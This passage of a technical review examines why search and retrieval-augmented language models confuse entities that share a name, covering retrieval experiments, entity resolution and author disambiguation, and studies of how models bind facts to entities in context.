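To test how shared names affect search, the researchers picked 1,400 papers with a shared name and 1,400 with a unique one. Each query combined the paper's name with three distinctive words from its abstract, chosen by a fixed rule. For a PRISM paper on leukaemia cells, the words were "cytoplasmic", "perinuclear" and "lymphoblastic". BM25, searching titles only, ranked the right paper first in 85.1% of searches for unique names and 59.4% of searches for shared ones.

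The two groups could have differed in other ways, so the researchers paired each shared-name paper with a unique-name paper from the same year and subject category, with a title of similar length. A crowded field has more similar papers to confuse with the target, and a field's vocabulary changes over the years. Title length affects BM25 directly, and a longer title has more words a query might match. These three factors were roughly equal within each pair, so they can't explain much of the 25.7-point gap (95% interval 22.5 to 28.7 points).

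The pairing doesn't control for the type of name. Popular names such as TRACE are often ordinary words, which can also appear elsewhere in other papers' titles, while unique names are more likely to be invented. The gap therefore shows how much harder shared-name papers are to find, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a name.

Ning and colleagues then limited the search to papers with the right name, without changing how the titles were scored. BM25's success rate rose from 59.4% to 70.6%, so a namesake outranked the target in about 29% of the original searches, and only papers with different names outranked it in another 11%. The success rate of MiniLM, a small embedding model, rose much more, from 24.4% to 74.0%. In about half of all the original searches, MiniLM had ranked the target above every namesake but below a paper with another name. This is strong evidence that embeddings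 can give a name too little weight.

Indexing more text helps a lot. With abstracts as well as titles in the index, a stronger embedding model, E5, ranked the right paper first in 87.9% of searches for shared names and 94.8% of searches for unique ones. These figures are higher than real searches would produce, because the query words came from the same abstracts, and a person who half remembers a paper would choose less helpful words. When DeepSeek-Flash, a language model, was given only the titles of all the papers with the right name, it chose the right paper in 89.2% of cases.

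Papers that share a name are harder to tell apart when they are in the same field. Where exactly two papers shared a name, BM25 picked the right one 80.0% of the time if they were on different topics and 66.9% if they were on the same one, though the second figure is based on only 59 papers. Two papers called AutoInit both propose ways to set a neural network's starting values. Given the clues "exploding", "initialization" and "vanishing", BM25 and both embedding models chose the wrong one when they had only titles to work from. The study didn't test written answers, but readers could easily miss the error if a summary blended the two AutoInit methods, while most would notice if one mixed leukaemia cells with AI safety.

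### Which stage went wrong?

Leung and colleagues sort RAG errors into 16 types, grouped by the stage that caused them: cutting documents into passages, the first search, reranking or writing. Many of the errors that arise before writing involve a missing fact about one entity.

| Stage | Error type | Example from their system |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting | Overchunking | A passage mentioned a company's "user-friendly platform", but the sentence that said what it was had been cut off |
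| First search | Missed retrieval | The question concerned financing at Vanguard Media Group and Energex Corp., but all the top passages were about one company |
| First search | Semantic drift | The passages discussed the cases of M. Cooper and Y. Nelson, but left out Nelson's sentence |
| Reranking | Low recall | The search found H. Price's eight-year sentence, but the reranker dropped it, and the answer called G. Torres's four years the longer sentence |
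| Reranking | Low precision | Irrelevant passages mentioned New York, and the answer placed Retail Emporium on the New York Stock Exchange |

A missing fact about one entity can lead to conflation if the model fills the gap with another entity's facts. The stock exchange example comes close to this, since the corpus had no information on where Retail Emporium's shares were traded and the model took its answer from unrelated text.

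None of the 16 types is specific to passages that fit the question but concern the wrong entity. A clause from the wrong confidentiality agreement might count as semantic drift or low precision, depending on the stage that let it through. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test on company filings, has a similar gap. Its three retrieval errors are for evidence that the search missed, ranked too low, or returned among distractors, and none is specific to passages about another company. A team that counts errors in either way could have a serious problem with namesakes and not see it in the totals.

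## Can a system sort documents by entity before it writes?

Sorting documents by entity works well when they contain a unique identifier or enough detail to identify the entity without one. It is much less reliable when they have neither. A bad sort can do more harm than not sorting, because the model then receives documents about two people as if they were all about one.

### Linking to a catalogue and grouping without one

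Entity linking matches each mention of a name to an entry in a catalogue, such as Wikidata or a company register. Entity resolution groups documents without a catalogue, so that each group concerns one entity.

*LEAD* (Tuccari, Giammei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Davide Rossi, a name shared by three Italian academics at the end of 2024. Two worked at the University of Bologna, in computer science and electronic engineering, and the third was a legal historian in Trieste. If a catalogue lists all three, the software has to choose one for each document or decide that the document is about someone else. Without a catalogue, it also has to work out how many Davide Rossis there are.

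Both tasks start with candidate selection. Comparing every pair of documents soon takes too much computation, since *n* documents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or almost 50 million for 10,000 documents. Resolution software therefore divides the records into blocks and compares only records in the same block. For authors, a block usually holds everyone with the same surname and first initial, so the three Rossis would share a block with any Daniela Rossi.

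Later steps cannot recover anything this step misses. Tuccari and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of publications, for 39,812 Italian academics by name, city and year, and found no candidate profile for 41% of them. Some of these people have no publications in Scopus, but the search may have missed profiles for others.

The next step is pairwise comparison. The software, which may be a language model, estimates how likely two records are to concern the same entity. For authors, the clues include coauthors, universities, topics and cited works.

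Entity resolution then needs a third step, clustering, to turn these pairwise decisions into groups. The simplest rule, transitive closure, puts A, B and C in one group if A matches B and B matches C, even if A and C look nothing alike. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) describes stricter rules. One admits a record only if it directly matches the record at the group's centre, and another requires every pair in the group to be similar enough.

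An identifier makes most of this work unnecessary. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives everyone who files with it a number called a Central Index Key, and researchers can register for an ORCID number. Two documents with the same number concern the same entity, even if they spell its name differently.

### Ten documents about three people

Suppose a search finds ten documents about the three John Hemmings whom Llama blended into one biography. Five concern the explorer, three the second man and two the third. The usual scores count pairs of documents:

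precision = pairs correctly put together / all pairs put together

recall = pairs correctly put together / all pairs that belong together

Five documents form 10 pairs, three form 3 and two form 1, so 14 pairs belong together. Suppose one wrong link joins the explorer's group to the second man's. The eight documents in the new group form 28 pairs and the remaining two form 1, for a total of 29. Only 14 of these are right, so precision falls to 48%, but recall is still 100%. The 15 wrong pairs each combine one of the explorer's five documents with one of the second man's three.

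Software that splits too readily makes the opposite error. If it divides the explorer's five documents into groups of three and two, it puts together only 8 pairs (3 + 1 + 3 + 1). All 8 are correct, so precision is 100%, but recall drops to 57%.

| Sizes of the groups | Pairwise precision | Pairwise recall | B-cubed precision | B-cubed recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2 (correct) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
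| 8, 2 (false merge) | 48% | 100% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 3, 2, 3, 2 (false split) | 100% | 57% | 100% | 76% |

The B-cubed scores in the table are a common alternative. The number of pairs grows with the square of a group's size, so large groups dominate the pairwise scores. B-cubed precision instead calculates, for each document, the share of its group that concerns the same person, then averages these shares. After the false merge, the share is 5/8 for each of the explorer's documents, 3/8 for each of the second man's and 1 for the other two. B-cubed recall uses the share of all documents about that person that are in the group.

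Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni (2026), in *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation*, set out both kinds of score and argue that precision should come first, because false merges are harder to correct later than false splits. The same is usually true of written answers. After the false split, a biography of the explorer may omit what is in the other two documents, but what it includes can still be true. After the false merge, the model has eight documents that supposedly describe one man. But a split will also badly mislead readers if one group contains an accusation, the other contains the acquittal, and the answer uses only the first group.

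Published scores can hide false merges. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026), a study of the names attached to software changes, notes that some tests contain only records known to belong together. Such a test can show when software wrongly separates one person's records, but not when it combines different people's, so software that put every record in one group would get a perfect score.

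### How one wrong match leads to others

Transitive closure can turn one error into many. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) illustrates this with three records for restaurants called "Sakura Sushi". The software never compared the first record with the third, but both matched the second, so it grouped a restaurant in Portland with one in Seattle.

On a small, clean set of restaurant records, this rule did no damage. On another dataset, where the software made more false matches, the rule chained unrelated records into enormous groups because they shared common values. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.667 to 0.002. The remedy was to compare records across two groups before merging them, and to stop the merge if there was any evidence against it.

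Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* that language models have a similar weakness when they compare a new record with a whole group. They used records of 266 French companies and withheld the official company numbers from the models. They gave each model between one and sixteen verified records of a company, with names, cities and postcodes, and asked whether a further record belonged to the same company.

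Some of the further records came from other companies with similar names. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly accepted 4.5% of these when given one verified record and 36.8% when given sixteen. The increase ranged from 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points across six open-weight models. It was 24 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 22 for Claude Haiku 5.5, so these newer commercial models have the problem too.

More records give a model more evidence, and Qwen2.5-32B also accepted 87.6% of the records that did belong, up from 18.4%. But its ability to rank true matches above false ones improved only from 0.72 to 0.80, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the change therefore came from the model requiring less evidence to accept a match. Longer prompts don't explain this shift, since repeating one record sixteen times had almost no such effect.

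A false merge also made the next one more likely. Qwen3-32B accepted 33.0% of further records from a similarly named company when all four records in a group were correct, but 64.9% when one of the four already came from that company. All six open-weight models showed this pattern. The main effect, the lower standard for larger groups, did not appear with Czech and Bulgarian records, where one full address was enough to identify a company. The danger is therefore greatest when each document contains little information that identifies its subject.

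### Telling authors apart

Author disambiguation is a good test of sorting documents by person, because many authors share a name and papers contain many clues to who wrote them. Tuccari and colleagues had Scopus profiles for two Davide Rossis in Bologna and used the works cited in each to identify the electronic engineer's. Of the works cited in the engineer's profile, 92.2% were also cited by other Italian academics in his field, compared with 5.7% for the other profile, which belonged to a computer scientist.

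Their system accepts a profile if this overlap is at least 15%. It passes the rest to a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, along with the titles and keywords of the candidate's papers. The researchers tested it on 606 difficult candidate matches, of which 394 were correct. Precision was 96.2% and recall 97.2%, or about 15 false matches and 11 missed ones. They chose the 15% threshold because it did best on these same cases, so the scores may be slightly inflated.

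The citation check alone found 92.9% of the true matches in less than two seconds, with a precision of 96.6%. Llama alone took an hour and a half and found 89.8%, with a slightly higher precision of 97.7%.

Results are worse when there are no existing profiles and the software has to group papers from scratch. Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *GRAND-HC*, report a precision of 88.1% and a recall of 88.4% on one standard dataset, where an average of 66 authors share each name. On another, precision was 81.1% and recall was 91.2%, so nearly one in five of the pairs of papers the software grouped together were by different people. These datasets differ too much from the Italian one for a direct comparison, but the scores are among the best published for the task.

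Sun and colleagues also found that older methods tend to merge authors with few papers into a prolific namesake. For nearly 40% of the shared names, one person wrote more than half of the papers, and software trained on such data mostly learns to recognise that person. Obscure namesakes are therefore at a disadvantage when documents are sorted, as well as in search.

Checking with a second model is a weak safeguard. The two Claude models that made the same mistake about the Kims agreed on only 42% of the 372 borderline pairs in *Beyond coauthorship*.

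### Three people called Lozano

These studies score the sorting but not the answers a system then writes. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Amin (2026) tested answers using 167,050 filings from 10,511 companies that report to the SEC. Amin compared three designs on 20 questions, asking each question three times per design, for a total of 180 attempts. All three used the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

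In the first design, vector search, the model received the eight passages whose embeddings were closest to the question. In the second, text-to-SQL, it wrote a database query and answered from the returned rows. The third used a knowledge graph, which stores people, companies and filings as points joined by labelled links such as "director of". The model wrote a query to find the companies the question concerned, usually by matching a person to an identifier. Ordinary software then fetched those companies' filings by number.

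| | Vector search | Text-to-SQL | Knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions solved on all three attempts (of 20) | 3 | 10 | 16 |
| Attempts passed (of 60) | 9 | 36 | 50 |
| Refusals | 39 | 8 | 1 |
| Confident falsehoods | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Tokens (pieces of text the model read or wrote) | 118,185 | 144,068 | 520,929 |

All six falsehoods conflated different people with the same surname. Asked about companies where Monica Lozano was an officer or director, the text-to-SQL system included Mondelez and Ternium, which are linked to Mariano and Santiago Lozano instead. The database contained the same information as the graph, but the model's queries searched it by surname. Identifiers in the data therefore don't prevent conflation unless the system uses them to choose the person before it collects the facts.

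Amin noticed that a better description of the database made this problem worse. The text-to-SQL system had previously refused more of the questions about people, but with the new description it could write queries that returned results, and it answered with other people's companies. Vector search mostly failed because it returned passages about the wrong companies, but it usually refused to answer and never gave a confident false answer.

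The knowledge graph's zero falsehoods show that it avoided surname mix-ups, but not that everything it wrote was true. Amin counted a wrong answer as a falsehood only if it named a company known to be wrong or cited the wrong filing. When asked for the most common place of incorporation among all subsidiaries, the graph system correctly answered Delaware but gave the number of subsidiaries there as 2,415 instead of 62,504. Amin counted this as an ordinary failure. On counting questions like this one, the graph system passed 6 of 15 attempts, while text-to-SQL passed all 15.

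It also used 3.6 times as many tokens as text-to-SQL. The study is small, with only five questions of each kind, written by the person who built the graph. Amin deliberately chose people with shared surnames, so the six falsehoods in 180 attempts can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users would see one. The choice of model also matters. When Amin had Claude Haiku 4.5 use the graph to answer one of the questions about people, it found only one of the person's three companies.

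### Building a catalogue along the way

If no catalogue exists, a system can build one as it reads. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) does this for GPTKB 2.0, a database of 1.6 million entities. Its facts come from GPT-5.1's memory instead of retrieved documents, but the sorting problem is much the same.

Suppose the database already has an entry for Munich, described as the capital of Bavaria, and GPT-5.1 generates the statement that Munich is a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric. The software finds the five existing entries with the most similar names. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, receives the statement and the five descriptions and can select an entry, "none of the above" or "unsure". Here it should select "none of the above", since a city isn't an actor's work. GPT-5.1 then writes a description of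 the new entity, the 2005 film, and GPT-5-mini compares it with the descriptions of entries that have exactly the same name.

That last comparison is important for very common names, because five candidates can't cover every entity that shares the name. The finished database keeps 309 different entities called "Faculty of Law" separate. In a version without this step, 22% of sampled entities still had duplicates elsewhere in the database.

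Hu and colleagues checked 100 decisions of each kind by hand:

| Decision | Correct when the names were the same | Correct when the names differed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | 98 | 91 |
| Keep apart | 100 | 95 |

Most of the errors are false merges of things with different names. For example, the database treats GSettings, an interface for programmers, as another name for dconf, the storage system it commonly uses. One of the two same-name errors, which is closer to the cases in court, merged Eleonora Gonzaga, mother of a sixteenth-century Duke of Urbino, with a later Eleonora Gonzaga who married the Holy Roman Emperor in 1622. Both were Italian noblewomen from the same family, so a one-line description did little to help the model tell them apart.

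The project took 70 days and cost $6,992. *GPTKB Studio* lets users run the same method with cheaper models, and 78% of its merges were correct in a sample of 61. It has a "cautious" setting that allows merges only between very similar names. For the topic of Babylon, the setting raised the share of correct merges from 73% to 87%, but the database grew from 662 to 1,104 entities, partly because it contained more duplicates.

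A system can also let a person decide. The tool MIMEO (Kassis, 2026) collects a named expert's public work and turns it into a file for AI agents. Before collecting anything, it runs one web search and uses a model to check whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user picks the right person from a list. If no user is present, the program stops and explains how to specify the expert. Stopping makes sense here because the question takes seconds to answer and agents may use the file many times.

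Choosing the right person at the start doesn't guarantee that every later document is about them. MIMEO checks that quotations appear in the pages it collected, but Kassis warns that a match doesn't prove the page is about the right person. No study of MIMEO measured how often its first check catches a shared name.

### People without an identifier

Even official records often lack identifiers. About 74% of the French suppliers in Han and colleagues' source had a valid company number, compared with only about a third of the Czech and Bulgarian entries. In 2022, Italy's register of academics listed a Scopus number for 35% of them. American companies have to list their significant subsidiaries, but the lists contain no identifiers, so Amin had to match subsidiaries by name and considers the name matching the weakest part of the study's design.

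Private individuals on the open web usually aren't listed in any public catalogue. Governments give people identity numbers, but news sites and forums don't print them. A scientific paper lists coauthors, a university and dozens of references, while a report of a criminal trial may give only a surname, an age and a town. None of the accuracy figures above come from pages like trial reports, so they are weak evidence about whether a search engine could have distinguished Ashley MacIsaac from the other MacIsaac.

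Sorting whole documents also can't help when one document covers several people, as Martin Bernklau's trial reports and Wikipedia's article on James Keene do. Even after a perfect sort, the model would have to work out which facts in those documents belong to whom.

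## Why do models mix up entities whose documents they have in front of them?

Language models match facts to entities using several internal signals, which become less reliable when a text covers many similar entities. A shared name probably weakens these signals further, but the main experiments didn't test this because they used distinct names. Associations learned in training can also favour the wrong entity. They cause many errors when a model answers from memory, but very few when it has a clear profile of each candidate.

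### How a model connects Bob to Bangkok

Suppose a model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To answer where Bob lives, it has to connect him to Thailand rather than France, which researchers call binding. The model has to make this connection while reading, because this Alice and this Bob exist only in the text and it couldn't have learned about them in training.

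Inside the model, each word becomes a list of numbers, its activations, which change from layer to layer as the model takes in the context. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) looked for the connection by swapping activations between inputs:

1. Run the model on the text about Alice and Bob and save all the activations.
2. Run it on a second text with other people and countries.
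3. In the first run, replace the activations of one word, such as "France", with those of the matching word from the second, such as "Italy". Leave everything else as it was.
4. Ask where Alice and Bob live.

If the model now puts Alice in Rome and leaves Bob in Bangkok, the activations at that one word must hold the country the model connects to Alice. LLaMA 30B, an open model from 2023, did this.

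Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model matches each person to a country using "binding IDs", abstract tags that it adds to the activations. Alice and France share one tag, and Bob and Thailand share another. When they swapped the two countries' tags, accuracy fell from 99% to 0% for the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second. Swapping the people's tags as well restored accuracy to 97% and 99%, because each person again had the same tag as the right country. Random changes of the same kind had almost no effect.

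The tags depend heavily on order of mention. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) used texts that place seven objects in seven boxes, starting with coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M. In Llama 2 7B, the activations for the boxes lay roughly along a line, in the order in which the text mentioned them. Moving Box Z's activations one step along that line made the model answer that Box Z contained the stone. Further steps gave objects from later in the list, with some repeated or skipped because the line has no sharp divisions. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a two-dimensional version, a grid in which one direction stands for the entity and the other for the kind of fact.

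### Three signals in a list of twenty

Order of mention explains a model's answers well when there are two or three pairs to track, but poorly when there are many. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on lists of up to 20 groups of facts. It found that the models combine three signals.

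The positional signal is the place of the right group in the list. The lexical signal is the name in the question, which leads to the group containing that name. The reflexive signal is a pointer to the answer itself, which the model has already found through the question. These models need the pointer because they read from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the activations for "tea" can include information about Tim, but those for "Tim" can't include anything about tea. So if the question is who loves tea, the model needs some other way to find Tim.

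To separate the signals, the researchers wrote pairs of texts in which each signal leads to a different answer. In one text, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the activations at the end of the second question into the model's run on the first text, just before it retrieved its answer. If the copy had no effect, the model would still answer tea.

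| Signal | What the copy carries over | Resulting answer in the first text | Where the signal is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | Jam | The middle of a long list |
| Lexical | The name "Ann" | Ale | When the answer comes first in its group |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | Pie | When the answer comes last in its group |

In a list of 20 groups, position alone largely determined the model's answer at the beginning and end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. Many of the other answers in the middle came from groups close to the one that position indicated, so the positional signal there seems not to reliably distinguish neighbouring groups.

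The researchers then wrote a formula that gives each group *i* a score:

score(*i*) = bell curve around the indicated position + lexical bonus + reflexive bonus

Each bonus goes only to the group its signal picks out, while the bell curve spreads over several groups and is widest in the middle of the list. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula scored 0.95 for how well it matched Gemma 2 2B's answers. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating all 20 groups as equally likely (0.50).

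The researchers designed these texts so that the signals conflict. In ordinary text the signals usually agree, and when the researchers made two of them agree, Gemma consistently answered correctly. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how binding works than of how often it fails.

Long documents may make failure more likely. When the researchers put filler sentences that mentioned nobody between the groups, up to a total of about 10,000 tokens, the lexical signal weakened. The positional signal nearly disappeared for groups in the first half of the text, except the very first. Retrieved passages are also long, and unlike the filler, they are full of other people, dates and places.

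### What changes when two people share a name

Every name in those lists was different. Suppose instead that the prompt contains passages about two men called Dick Hanley, and the question is when Dick Hanley was born. The lexical signal would now lead to both men, and nothing in the question would favour the right one. The position and the pointer would be little help, because the model works them out from the name in the question.

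This is an inference, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't test repeated names. In the closest variant they tested, the lexical signal carried a name that didn't appear in the text. The model then relied on position and often chose a nearby group. A missing name differs from a duplicate, but neither identifies a single group.

There is also evidence that a model represents the same name differently when it refers to different entities. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) examined sentences with ambiguous names such as Georgia, which is both a country and an American state. At the input layer of Llama 2 7B, the activations for the two Georgias were mixed. By layer 8, the surrounding words had separated them, and a score for how well the activations grouped by entity had risen from 0.38 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

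That reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A passage about a swimmer gives the model context for "Dick Hanley", while a short question about Dick Hanley gives it almost none. The model may therefore tell the two men apart in the documents but be unable to tell which one the question is about. Context may also help less with two judges called Day than with the two Georgias, because the judges are more likely to appear in similar sentences.

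*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) tested repeated category labels rather than people's names. Models read a stream of entries such as "visual art: impressionism" and, later, "visual art: baroque", covering 46 categories with between 3 and 300 values each. When asked for the latest value in each category, the 39 models averaged 94% accuracy with 3 values per category and 3% with 300.

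In 56.1% of the errors, the model gave another value from the right category. In 42.5% it gave no value, and in only 0.7% it gave a value from a different category. These figures are weaker evidence that sharing a label causes confusion than they seem, because the question itself makes answers from other categories unlikely. For example, "baroque" doesn't fit a question about a musical instrument, whatever the labels.

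In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) kept the input the same length and found that accuracy still fell as more values shared a label, so length doesn't explain the mix-ups. Telling the models to ignore the earlier values helped only slightly.

Some recent models do much better. On Chattaraj and Raj's summary score for finding the latest value, which has a maximum of about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 170 and OpenAI's o1 only 22. The right value in this task differs from the others only in coming last, whereas a birth date in an article about a swimmer comes with much more information about whose it is.

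### Finding the right item and misreading it

A model can go wrong by looking in the wrong place, or by looking in the right place and misreading what is there. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested both possibilities in 15 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The models read a series of letters and judged whether each one matched the letter a fixed number of places earlier. Some letters were lures, which matched a letter at the wrong distance. When the fixed distance was two, the models wrongly accepted a median of 79% of lures that matched a letter next to the right position, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters.

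Gong measured attention, the weight a model gives each earlier word when it processes the current one. When models missed a true match, their attention was on the right letter in all but 7% to 16% of cases, depending on the distance. When they accepted a lure, their attention was on a neighbouring letter in more than 90% of cases, usually the lure itself.

The models' activations nevertheless contained the information needed to reject the lures, though the models made little use of it in their answers. A simple classifier that read the activations correctly identified 95% of the accepted lures at a distance of two and 86% at a distance of three.

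Gong then tried two changes to the models. Concentrating attention more sharply raised sensitivity, which is 0 at chance, by a median of 0.05 at best. Weakening the identity of every letter except the right one raised it by 0.60. The second change isn't a practical remedy because it requires knowing the right letter in advance, but it shows that competing items caused many of the errors.

The lures are the closest thing here to namesakes, because the same symbol appears in two places and only the context shows which one is relevant. If names behave like letters, a model could use a fact about the wrong Hanley even though its activations distinguish the two men. This might be why the label "Swimmer" in a passage title didn't prevent Llama's error in Chiang and Lee's experiment. The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because nobody has looked inside the model during that kind of error.

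*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) reports another case in which a model holds information but doesn't use it. Qwen3-32B was given descriptions of eight characters. While the model read about one character, its activations also contained a second copy of the previous character's trait, stored separately. The model used this copy to answer who came after Alice in the list, but not to answer who was tall.

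Another test used sentences that force a model to connect two people to one word: "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." Many models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, struggled when asked what Bob prepares, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded. Some weaknesses in binding have therefore disappeared from the best models, and findings from small open models may not apply to them.

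Models are also more likely to mix up entities when they have more facts to keep track of. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave models lists that pair entities with tasks, added distracting text, and asked for one entity's task. They recorded the number of pairs at which a model's accuracy fell below the halfway point between chance and its accuracy with a single pair. Across 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters, that number ranged from 3 to 24, the highest the test could measure. The median was 3 for models trained with pre-2023 methods and 16 for newer ones. Larger models didn't always do better. In one older family, the number stayed between 3 and 6 even though the largest model was 29 times the size of the smallest.

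### When training favours the wrong person

A model also brings associations from training to the documents it reads. These are easiest to see when there are no documents. *To Know or Not To Know?* (2024) asked models about names shared by a person and a company, and found that they usually chose the meaning that was more popular on Wikipedia. When asked for Boeing's date of birth, models never took Boeing to be a person, but they gave birth dates for Tesla and Disney, whose human namesakes are better known. Chen and colleagues found a similar bias in search engines, so a famous person may be favored both when documents are retrieved and when the model reads them.

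Popularity is a reasonable guide when a question contains no other clue. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder case, in which the question contains a fact that determines the answer. In its test, Scientist QA, models choose between two scientists with similar careers. The researchers started with 9,090 scientists on Wikipedia, removed the names from their profiles, and selected the pairs whose profiles were most alike. Google's Gemini then wrote a description that fits both scientists in a pair, followed by one fact that rules out one of them. After filtering, 2,925 questions remained.

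One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture, was a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, and never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model must choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten because Einstein won the prize. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model whether Einstein had won it and whether Witten had. These two questions, called probes, test whether the model can state the deciding facts when it doesn't have to compare the two physicists.

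The table gives error rates in percent. All the models were without web search.

| Model and setting | Names only | Names only, where both probe answers were right | With both profiles in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90 | 18.99 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22 | 2.62 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.23 | 34.46 | 3.38 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56 | 6.04 | 0 |
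| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 2.50 | 2.01 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | 3.15 | 2.59 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76 | 7.91 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26 | 6.25 | 0 |

Gemini's low error rates may partly reflect its role in writing the questions.

The probes rule out simple ignorance as the cause of many of the errors. Depending on the model, 36% to 80% of the wrong choices were on questions where it had answered both probes correctly, and at most 5.5% were on questions where it had answered both incorrectly. The probes are yes-or-no questions, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but luck can hardly explain all of them. Claude and DeepSeek also made far fewer errors with more thinking, which suggests that they had the facts but had failed to apply them.

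Fame doesn't explain the errors either. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions, but every model made fewer mistakes on those than on the rest. For Claude with low thinking, the error rate was 17.4% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 34.2% when not. This is probably because models have learned more about famous people and can rule them out more easily. The probe results support this explanation. When GPT-5.2 with high thinking failed only one of the two probes, its error rate was 46% if that probe was about the wrong candidate and 32% if it was about the right one, and other models showed the same pattern.

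So fame makes a model more likely to choose a famous person when it has only an ambiguous name, but can make it less likely to choose that person when the question includes a fact that rules them out. This difference matters for namesakes because a user's question may contain only the name.

Hu, Tong and colleagues think the errors come from more specific associations, such as Einstein with relativity. If a prompt says a physicist did not formulate special relativity, the model may still choose Einstein because the two appear together so often in its training text. In the simplest version of their theory, the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two candidate answers, so the model picks the one with the more frequent association. That is a strong assumption, because the prompt contains the fact that should decide between them.

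A more general version allows the evidence in the prompt to multiply or divide the weight of each association by up to a factor *B*. The wrong associations then outweigh the right ones if

frequency of wrong associations / frequency of right associations > *B*²

If *B* is 10, for example, an advantage of more than 100 to 1 guarantees this. Clear documents should make *B* large, which fits the fact that the models made almost no errors when they had both profiles. The theory is still unconfirmed, because the researchers couldn't measure how often these associations appeared in the models' training text.

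Similar errors occur outside science. GPT-5.2 correctly answered 464 of 500 questions about athletes, 452 of 500 about musicians and 413 of 500 about buildings, or 88.6% overall. It answered both probes correctly 85% of the time in each set, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the lower score on buildings.

### Which errors would each explanation predict?

More than one of these explanations may apply to the same answer, but they lead to different predictions about which entity's facts the model will use and what would change its answer.

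| Explanation | Error it predicts | What should change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred position | A fact from a neighbouring passage, especially in the middle of a long prompt | Reordering the passages |
| Identical names | A namesake's fact, even from a distant passage | Adding a description, such as "the swimmer", to the question |
| Interference from other facts | Another entity's fact, although the activations contain the right match | Removing passages about other entities |
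| Associations from training | A familiar entity or fact that the documents contradict or don't mention | Supplying a clear profile of each candidate |

The evidence for blurred position and interference is causal, because researchers changed a model's activations and its answers changed too. But it comes from open models and artificial lists, so it is of little use for estimating how often a current commercial model would confuse two people in a web search. Scientist QA tested commercial models, but without examining their activations. Its results suggest that training is a weak explanation for errors in answers based on good documents, since there were no errors in six of the eight settings when both profiles were available. Those profiles were short and tidy and had different names at the top, so the results don't rule out a larger effect of training in a prompt full of long passages about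 namesakes.

Individual cases fit some explanations better than others. Both dates in the Hanley biography were in Wikipedia, so the error can be explained without anything the model learned in training. Leung and colleagues' system confused the defendants Ward and Ruiz even though their names were different, which suggests interference or blurred position. If a model gives an accurate fact about a famous namesake who appears in none of the retrieved passages, the fact most likely came from training.

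In the Hanley biography, Llama may have connected each date to the right Hanley and then used both dates because the request was for one biography of one man. That would not be a binding error, and a model with perfect binding would still make the mistake unless it first recognised that the passages described two people. Binding experiments can't detect this failure, since their questions always refer to one entity and have one right answer.

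## How often do models keep same-name entities apart, and what helps them?

Models often fail to keep namesakes apart, even when every document they receive is short and accurate. On AmbigDocs, the test that includes the two Senators Grundy, five models from 2023 or earlier merged namesakes in about a fifth of their answers and left at least one out in an even larger share. Worked examples in the prompt help, as does having the model process each document separately, but most of the measured gains are in completeness, and a more complete answer can still merge namesakes. Nobody appears to have published results on these tests for the leading commercial models of 2026, so their error rates are unknown.

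### From one document to several

Lee and colleagues built AmbigDocs almost entirely with software. They started from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a name, and split those articles into 100-word documents. For each name, they looked for two documents about different entities that shared a run of four to nine words. Such documents tend to cover the same kind of topic without being near-copies. A language model then wrote a question that the two documents answer differently. One example asks for the primary use of Lake Whitney, a name shared by a water source in Connecticut and a flood-control reservoir in Texas. Another model searched for further answers in documents about other entities with the same name.

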